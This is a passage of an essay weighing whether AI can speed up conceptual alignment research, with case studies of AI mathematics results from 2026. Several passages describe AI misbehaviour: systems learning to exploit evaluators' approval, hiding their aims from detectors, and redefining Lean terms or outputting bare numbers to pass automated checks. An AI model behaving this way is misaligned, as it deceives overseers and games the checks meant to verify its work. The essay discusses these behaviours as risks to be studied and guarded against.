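Suppose, for illustration, that proving theorems takes 40% of a project's time, and that AI makes it 100 times faster while everything else takes as long as before. A project of 100 weeks then needs 60 weeks for the other work and 0.4 weeks for the proofs, so it goes about 1.7 times faster. In general, if a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

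1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If proving takes 80% of the time, the factor is about 4.8, and even instant proofs could not raise it above 5.

The difference matters for MIRI's objection because a programme that needs thirty more years when only nine remain would take about eighteen years at the lower speed and just over six at the higher one. The true share is uncertain, but it was probably small for the two papers that led to logical induction, since Nate Soares thought the hard part was noticing the problem.

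AI may also bring the deadline forward. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that the scariest scenarios are those in which AI greatly speeds up the development of more powerful AI while safety research still depends on slow, scarce humans. If AI doubled the pace of AI development, the nine years would become four and a half, and the six-year programme would again finish too late. One commenter on the essay thought capabilities research might be easier to automate. Companies can ultimately judge it by revenue and try again after a failure, while people have to judge alignment research by their own fallible opinions. Automation would therefore answer MIRI's objection only if it sped up theory by more than it shortened the time available.

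### The case for being ready

A LessWrong user drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision in 2024 but never published it. In a comment on the newsletter in which MIRI announced the parting, the user said the letter's thesis was that the research might be critical and should be ready for "a possible AI assisted research window". This would be a period when AI systems can do useful research but are not yet too dangerous to use. If such a window exists, slow work beforehand could be valuable even without a pause, because it would supply the questions and definitions for much faster work later. The argument from time is far weaker if today's researchers don't have to finish the theory themselves.

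People would still need to give AI systems precise questions. An AI system can work on whether a given kind of agent would choose to modify itself, but if asked to explain agency, it has to guess what would count as an answer. People would also have to judge the results. In an online discussion of delegating alignment research, one participant argued that people become better at delegating it as they understand alignment better, because they can check more of the results. That is a reason to keep some people working on the theory even if AI will eventually do most of it.

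Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he was still interested in speeding up safety research with modern AI. He also wrote that his work on tiling was meant to find out when AI systems will want to preserve safety-relevant properties and when people can justifiably trust AI systems. Anyone who relies on AI for research needs an answer to the second question, so the theory would be especially useful before the research is automated. But this also limits how much of the theory people can safely leave to AI, since they would be relying on its work before they knew when to trust it.

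Automation could also improve the checks. A researcher with a fast automated prover could redefine logical inductors with twenty simpler kinds of trader and learn within days which of the proved properties still hold for each version. She could ask for counterexamples to a new definition on the day she wrote it, and discard a bad definition before anyone spent years building on it.

This would answer part of the critics' case, but it works best for requirements that researchers have already stated formally. For example, an automated search that tested only for consistency in the limit would have found little wrong with the crude method that gives every unproved statement probability 0, so somebody first had to require sensible guesses as well.

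### Why conceptual work is harder to evaluate

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. "Number go up" research is the easiest to judge, because people only need to see whether a score has improved. "Normal science" has no single score, but researchers can run experiments, test predictions or check the mathematics. In conceptual research they have none of these, so they have to judge a claim by thinking and arguing about it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where he thinks people have a much weaker record of agreement and clear progress.

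Agent foundations is partly normal science and partly conceptual research. Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science but lists "Logical Induction" among his examples of conceptual alignment research. He explains in a footnote that much of the contribution of formal alignment work is supposed to be the formalization itself, and that formal methods can't establish whether a formalization is adequate. An automated prover would therefore speed up the proofs, which are already the easiest part of the work to check.

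Carlsmith nevertheless thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He wants AI systems to start with empirical alignment research, where experiments can expose their mistakes, and to use a great deal of it to improve the methods for judging conceptual work. In one experiment he suggests, researchers would put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and test whether those people do better with help from AI, perhaps from two systems arguing opposite sides. In another, researchers would keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could use the system to reproduce them.

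This is a good reply to the critics because it treats the quality of the checks as something researchers can measure and improve. But these experiments depend on somebody already knowing the right answer. In agent foundations, the worrying mistakes are the ones nobody has recognised, and success with planted errors is only indirect evidence about them. Carlsmith admits that the experiments are harder to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research. He hopes to rely partly on narrow questions in philosophy, where experts often agree on what counts as good work even when they disagree about the conclusion. Agent foundations may lack even that agreement, since Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016 could not see the point of papers that MIRI considered important.

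He also gives a reason why conceptual research could be easier to automate than experimental work. Nobody has to wait for a laboratory, so an AI system could propose an argument, criticise it and revise it in minutes. This would be a great advantage if the system's criticism were reliable, but otherwise it could go through thousands of revisions without getting closer to the truth.

Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic. They point out that whole fields have misjudged ideas for a long time. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted the ether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Physics recovered because researchers could keep testing and revising their ideas. Alignment researchers can't safely do the same with a very powerful system, because they might discover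 their mistake only after releasing it. Bowkis and colleagues also count deciding which research directions are worth pursuing among the tasks that people judge badly, and this is the judgement that critics of agent foundations thought was missing.

Their argument mainly concerns assessments of whether a particular AI system is safe to release. A wrong definition of agency cannot lead to an unsafe release until somebody relies on it, so theorists have more freedom to make mistakes and revise their work. But they have had no equivalent of Michelson and Morley's experiments from which to learn which ideas to give up, and automated research labour would not by itself provide one.

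### Plausible but worthless output

In 2025 Demski warned about "slop", AI output that looks good but is worthless. He thought AI systems were becoming convincing faster than they were becoming truthful. He described a software developer who tried a tool that was supposed to build a whole application from a short request. After a few simple examples, the developer said it was like magic. Some hours later, he decided it had seemed so mainly because it worked well on the examples people try first. Demski expected later tools to stay impressive for days or weeks, and worried about faults that people would discover only after months or years. Faults in a theory of agency could easily stay hidden that long.

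One reader replied that an AI system that produces slop just doesn't work very well. If its ideas about safety were bad, the reader argued, its ideas for building more powerful AI should be bad too, so it would not be very dangerous. Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether a change improves an AI system in the short term, so they can throw away a hundred bad ideas and keep one that works. They have no such test for a change's long-term effects. Similarly, agent foundations researchers can check a proof quickly but have no such test for whether a definition is right.

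The reader also argued that slop isn't the basic problem, because people can wrongly convince themselves that they have solved alignment even without AI's help. This is true, but AI could make the mistake more common by giving them better arguments for it. Demski thought it would be much better for an early research system to say "I don't know" than to give a convincing wrong answer. He favoured work on making AI less sloppy, although he expected this to make AI more powerful too. He compared it to giving a reckless teenager, who is likely to run off a cliff sooner or later anyway, shoes that make him run faster but also improve his reactions and his wisdom. Another reader thought the benefit didn't justify making AI more powerful, because time was precious and companies already had plenty of reasons to feel confident.

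Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why mistakes in research done by AI may be harder to catch than mistakes in human research. When developers train a system on human approval, the mistakes that remain tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice. AI systems also make mistakes that people rarely would. A system that designs a test for hidden motives might name the file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Copies of one system share training and data, so they are likely to share mistakes, and a thousand favourable verdicts from them could provide little more evidence than one.

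The amount of output is a problem even when most of it is competent. *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, an essay about political science journals, reports that early AI-written submissions added only slightly to the workload because they were easy to recognise. Its greater concern is competent scholars who use AI to write papers good enough to pass peer review. It quotes the political scientist Andy Hall, who expects that a single academic will be able to write thousands of empirical papers a year, and calls hundreds "very plausible". Journals at least have established standards and many qualified reviewers. Agent foundations has few people with the combination of mathematical and philosophical skill that Demski looks for, so a similar increase would overwhelm the field much sooner.

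### Yudkowsky and Soares's distrust

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that people can't train an AI system to answer questions well if they can't recognise a good answer. In an online exchange about delegating alignment research to AI, he imagined Open Philanthropy in 2020 trying to train a system to say honestly whether the organisation's belief in "AGI in 2050" was groundless. If the judges always preferred essays that reassured them, the system would learn to reassure them. Yudkowsky said MIRI would have the same problem, because a system trained on MIRI's approval would learn to exploit the flaws in MIRI's judgement. He has also pointed out that he and Paul Christiano disagreed about alignment for ten years and other people couldn't work out who was right, even though both men were honest, which an AI system might not be.

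This argument supports the critics of agent foundations as well as the critics of automation. If people can't tell which alignment research is good, human researchers may also go wrong without noticing. Several people have made this point in reply to pessimists about automation, and one added that a long pause would then achieve little too. Carlsmith's partial answer is that reviewers usually have good evidence that a human colleague was trying to get the work right, but may lack this evidence for an AI system, so the same paper can deserve more trust if a person wrote it. Yudkowsky and Soares can also accept much of the point about human researchers, since they would rather leave alignment to people with enhanced minds than to today's researchers.

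Others reply that people successfully delegate work they could not do themselves, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. Checking is plainly easier for a long proof that a proof assistant can verify, but much less clearly so for a new definition of trust or agency, where it may require most of the insight that went into the definition.

The plan that provoked Yudkowsky's objection tried to avoid the problem by taking small steps. It starts with an AI system that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky doing three months of work. Copies of that system would create and check one that simulates six months of his work, which would create one that simulates a year, and so on up to decades. Each system would have to judge only a slightly more capable successor, and mainly whether that successor was hiding its real aims. Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling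 people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on. The plan's author replied that trust could last along the chain, though control would not. Vingean reflection is about whether an agent can trust a smarter one, so the plan depends on a problem that agent foundations researchers have been trying to solve.

Another participant objected that developers would not know what to do if they caught a system hiding its aims. Training it until the warning signs disappeared might teach it to hide better. One reply was that developers could keep a detector out of training and use it only to accept or reject finished systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all training methods produce honest systems, and that the detector catches 80% of dishonest systems and wrongly rejects none. Then 83% of the systems that pass will be honest. But if developers keep adjusting their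 methods until something passes, they select for systems the detector can't catch, so the figure becomes less reliable with every attempt.

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a merely human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem. A system smarter than humanity's geniuses might, they argue, but people could not trust it until they had already solved the problem. One critic replied that such a genius is unnecessary, and that many AI agents that people can trust with year-long machine learning projects would be enough. This is plausible for work that researchers can divide up, such as proving separate theorems or running many experiments. But a sceptic in the earlier exchange pointed out that some calculations have to go step by step, however many computers share the work. If a theory of agency requires insights that build on one another, a thousand agents may not reach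 it much sooner than ten.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that the research itself would make an AI system dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks alignment work would require a system to understand human psychology, game theory, computer security and the ways AI can fail. Soares broadly endorses the argument that good researchers must keep asking what they are really trying to do and why, and that an AI system that does this may change its aims. Carlsmith replies that not every worker in a field needs to share its distant goal, so developers could give AI systems limited tasks with short-term targets. This approach suits proofs and counterexamples, which a system can produce without pursuing the larger goal. It is less convincing for choosing definitions, because a researcher can hardly choose a good one without understanding its purpose.

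### When the other steps change too

The first calculation assumed that AI would speed up only the proofs. To see what happens without that assumption, suppose that each new definition takes ten months of work: three to devise it, four to prove what follows from it, and three to judge whether it captures the right idea. One definition in ten is good, so finding a good one takes 100 months on average. AI makes the proofs 100 times faster, as before. An automated search for counterexamples might also discard eight of every nine bad definitions before anyone works on them further, without discarding any good ones. Finally, AI might devise the definitions itself in almost no time.

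| Case (illustration only) | Months of work per good definition | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | – |
| Faster proofs | 60 | 1.7 times faster |
| Faster proofs and a search for counterexamples | 36 | 2.8 times faster |
| AI also devises the definitions, 1 in 10 is good, no search | 30 | 3.3 times faster |
| AI also devises the definitions, 1 in 50 is good, no search | 152 | 1.5 times slower |
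| AI also devises the definitions, 1 in 50 is good, with the search | 20 | 5.1 times faster |

If AI produces many more definitions but a smaller share of them are good, people spend so long judging bad ones that the work goes slower than without AI. Adding a search for counterexamples to the same large set of definitions makes the work faster than in any other case in the table. So faster tests can matter more than faster proofs, and they can make a low success rate acceptable.

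The table also assumes that people always judge correctly in the end, which the critics doubt. Suppose instead that they approve 90% of good definitions and 10% of bad ones. If one definition in ten is good, half of those they approve will be good. If one in fifty is good, only 16% will be, although the search for counterexamples would raise this to 62%. A larger volume of work can therefore make researchers' conclusions less reliable even if their judgement does not get worse.

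Their judgement may also get worse if developers train AI systems to win approval. Suppose people come to approve 80% of bad definitions because the systems have learned to make them look good. If one definition in ten is good, only 11% of the approved ones would be good, barely more than the 10% expected from choosing at random. The programme could meet MIRI's deadline with a theory that almost everyone accepted but that was probably wrong. Researchers could estimate these rates by adding definitions with known flaws to the work people judge, though this would not show how often people miss a kind of flaw that nobody has discovered yet.

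## What AI systems' results in mathematics and research show

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were settling mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. This supports one premise of the case for automating research labour, that proofs no longer need to take much human time. It is weaker evidence that AI could choose good definitions and questions, because in nearly every case mathematicians had already agreed on what the problem was.

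### Problems chosen in advance

In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that AI companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody can work out how often their systems succeed. Tom Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom avoided this problem in *FrontierMath Erdős* by fixing a list of 68 open conjectures before they tested any model. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Bloom is a mathematician who runs a website of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom chose the conjectures from 652 open problems, looking for the hardest and most interesting ones and requiring that a human solution to any of them be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

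Each model had one attempt to prove a conjecture or its negation in Lean, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had no human help or internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, settled two of the 68 conjectures. Two older OpenAI models and two Anthropic models settled none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it settled five conjectures at least once:

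| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74, on colouring infinite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126, on the prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 1, on sets whose sums are all different | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 548, on trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, on graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

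Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures failed. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original test.

Problem 1 shows how clear such a question can be. Take *n* whole numbers, none larger than N, and suppose that every selection of them adds up to a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured, in a problem that dates back to 1931, that N can never be less than some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The best construction before 2026 got N down to about 0.22 × 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Astra proved that for any ε above zero, however small, there are sets with

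N ≤ ε2<sup>*n*</sup>

so the conjecture is false. Nobody had to decide whether this counted as an answer, because Erdős's question already determined what would.

The score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on known results that are missing from Lean's library, Mathlib. The results also went out of date quickly. By 29 October, people or AI systems had settled 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which attributes many of the solutions to a single release by OpenAI that month. The solvers did not work under the same limits, so the 17 solutions are not a benchmark score. But anyone who used the September figures to estimate how much AI could speed up proofs would have been too pessimistic within two months.

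### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. They came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had given roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, so these figures don't give a success rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

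Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean proofs. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without Lean proofs might contain mistakes. It withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

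These 17 manuscripts are just over 2% of the total. That figure isn't an estimate of the error rate, since some revisions may have been minor and specialists need time to review hundreds of papers. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results that have no Lean proof, which are the majority.

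A sign error is easier to review than a poor definition because it has an exact location and everyone can agree it is wrong once somebody points it out.

Some manuscripts were too badly written to review easily. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told a reporter that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in an article reprinted in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* that a senior colleague found a claimed solution to one of his favourite problems among the model's results, but could not understand the paper. Others were more positive. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better, and Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era.

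Human review of written proofs takes a lot of expert time, even on a small scale. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems whose solutions mathematicians have not yet published, thirty expert referees assessed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. At least one AI system got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. The referees could also comment on novelty and clarity, which Lean does not measure, but the organisers would have to repeat the review for every new system. The number of papers that need such review is probably rising. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

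On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, is mathematically consistent enough to exist. The company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The committee said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Keeping the proof private may prevent a public mistake, but outsiders can't review it, which leaves five people to find any errors, much as MIRI's secrecy left its own researchers to find theirs.

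### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore kept a trusted copy of every formal statement. Their checker accepts a submission only if it proves that exact statement, leaves the statement's definitions unchanged, and assumes only Lean's standard axioms. Without these rules, a model could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true. The rules can't catch an error in the trusted copy itself. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their statements from a public library and used software to translate the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom compared each translation with the original problem.

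In an earlier project, described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran an AI agent on open problems written in Lean, including all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then in the same library. The agent settled nine of those 353 statements. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved only four. In two of the others it settled some parts or a variant, and the main problem remains open.

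The seventh, problem 741, is more instructive because it depends on the meaning of "density". The density of a set is the share of whole numbers that belong to it, but this share may never settle on a single value as one counts upwards. For example, the share of numbers with an odd number of binary digits keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. That set therefore has an upper density of two thirds and a lower density of one third, but no exact density. The agent proved that the answer to problem 741 is no if "density" means exact density and yes if it means upper density. The question is still open for lower density. Both proofs are correct, and a person has to decide which one answers Erdős's question.

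Automatic checks can also be unreliable for simpler kinds of answer. Some problems in HorizonMath, a benchmark of 101 open problems, require an exact formula, and a formula passes if it matches a known numerical value to high precision. A model could pass by writing down the number itself, so HorizonMath uses another AI model to reject such answers. A second benchmark requires objects that a program can test, such as a graph or an algorithm, but two of its problems were removed in July 2026 because their tests did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

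Another mistake is to treat a solved problem as open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing papers that Bloom did not know about, and Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Weil deleted it. Someone who knew the literature could have exposed this mistake, but a Lean proof would not have, since the solutions could all be correct.

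### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Even with the right statement, a Lean proof may not support the written argument that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave Astra a false proof of a true statement, that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1

The false proof factorised the left-hand side as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative when *x* = 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, Astra used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean accepted the result could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

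Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down after a finite time. In one step, the written proof limits the derivatives of a function, which measure how sharply it changes, using the derivatives of another function F:

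size of the first *m* derivatives ≤ C × (size of the first *m* + 4 derivatives of F)

The closest Lean result is weaker because it requires more information about F, namely *m* + 5 derivatives, to reach the same kind of conclusion. In another step, the Lean proof uses a substantially different argument and reaches a different bound.

OpenAI's solution may still be correct despite these differences. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and Anders Hansen, who led the work, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But if a mathematician builds on an intermediate result from the written proof, the Lean certificate may not cover that result. Bastounis and colleagues chose examples that illustrate the danger, so we can't tell from them how often AI systems mistranslate proofs.

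They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that doing so is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. This worst-case limit does not prevent careful people from translating one short conjecture correctly, since they can read earlier work on the problem or ask the conjecture's author what she meant.

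In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. The proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* predicted that reviewers would need weeks, partly because Lean could not confirm that Alpöge had stated the problem correctly.

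International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib took a day to certify both the statement and the proof, finishing on 21 November. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, and separate programs checked the proof. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general one. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) likewise says the two organisations endorsed the classical version.

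The check was so quick because other people had already written the statement in Lean and mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what it should say. Checking a definition in agent foundations resembles checking a formal statement, but without the agreed original:

| What has to match | Example | How people can check |
|---|---|---|
| A proof and its formal statement | The Riemann proof | Run independent proof checkers |
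| A formal statement and an agreed problem | "Density" in Erdős problem 741 | Compare it with the problem and its history |
| A Lean proof and a written proof | Navier–Stokes | Compare the arguments step by step |
| A definition and an informal idea | Logical induction and "good reasoning" | Look for counterexamples and ask whether the definition gives sensible answers |

Some problems in established mathematics are closer to the last row than the table suggests. When an Erdős problem had several possible meanings, Bloom had to choose the one that best captured its "spirit". He usually chose the hardest, and he could draw on the problem's history and Erdős's other writing. Most of the work of formalising "agency" or "trust" consists of making such choices, with much less to guide them.

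Parts of agent foundations could still use the same method. For example, researchers could test which properties of logical inductors still hold when the traders are simpler, since the logical induction criterion is exact enough to write in Lean. This would take some preparation, because Adamczewski and Bloom's format works only for conjectures that need little beyond the definitions in Mathlib. Demski's question of when one logical inductor *should* trust another does not yet fit the format, because somebody would first have to define justified trust.

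### Choosing questions and judging answers

Finding a problem can be harder than solving it. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says of his own research that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". A lemma is an intermediate result used to prove a larger one. Their benchmark gives the model the final statement, but the model still has to find its own lemmas. Astra's successes therefore show some ability to find useful statements, but they don't show that it could have chosen the 68 conjectures.

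The Riemann proof is stronger evidence of mathematical judgement, though Alpöge and Claude shared the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One step of Stepanov's method uses calculus in a way that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. By Alpöge's account, he replaced that step with a series of transformations, and Claude then determined how many of them the proof needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says that near the end it "far outpaced me". So Claude could make important choices within a plan, but Alpöge had chosen the problem and pointed the search towards a promising approach. This account comes from an employee of the company that makes Claude, although he also admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out.

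OpenAI's model may also have posed some of its own questions. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of certain problems in the October release, because the problems were so specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had invented these problems, but OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked. Even if the mathematicians are right, the questions came from fields with established definitions, and experts can judge whether the answers are interesting.

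Research on AI itself, where a question may have no single correct answer, provides more direct evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors who have spent months on a question may be hard to please. Still, the agents failed where critics of automation would expect, doing the technical work without producing research that experts accepted. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had reduced alignment failures that could be scored, but agent foundations has no such score for a new definition.

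An answer can be useful even if nobody understands it. Number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had spared him several technical complications, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* article. But he did not know whether anyone understood the proof, and reviewers had not yet confirmed it. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said in the same article that it is crucial in mathematics to know why something is true as well as what is true.

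How much this matters for agent foundations depends on what the theory is for. If researchers only wanted to know whether a certain design for trustworthy successors is possible, a checked proof that nobody understood could save them years, provided the definitions were sound. Such a proof would do little for deconfusion, which is supposed to change how people think. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was delighted by the Riemann result but found it slightly unsatisfying, and noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge says he intends to work through the argument and write it up properly, which will still take human time.
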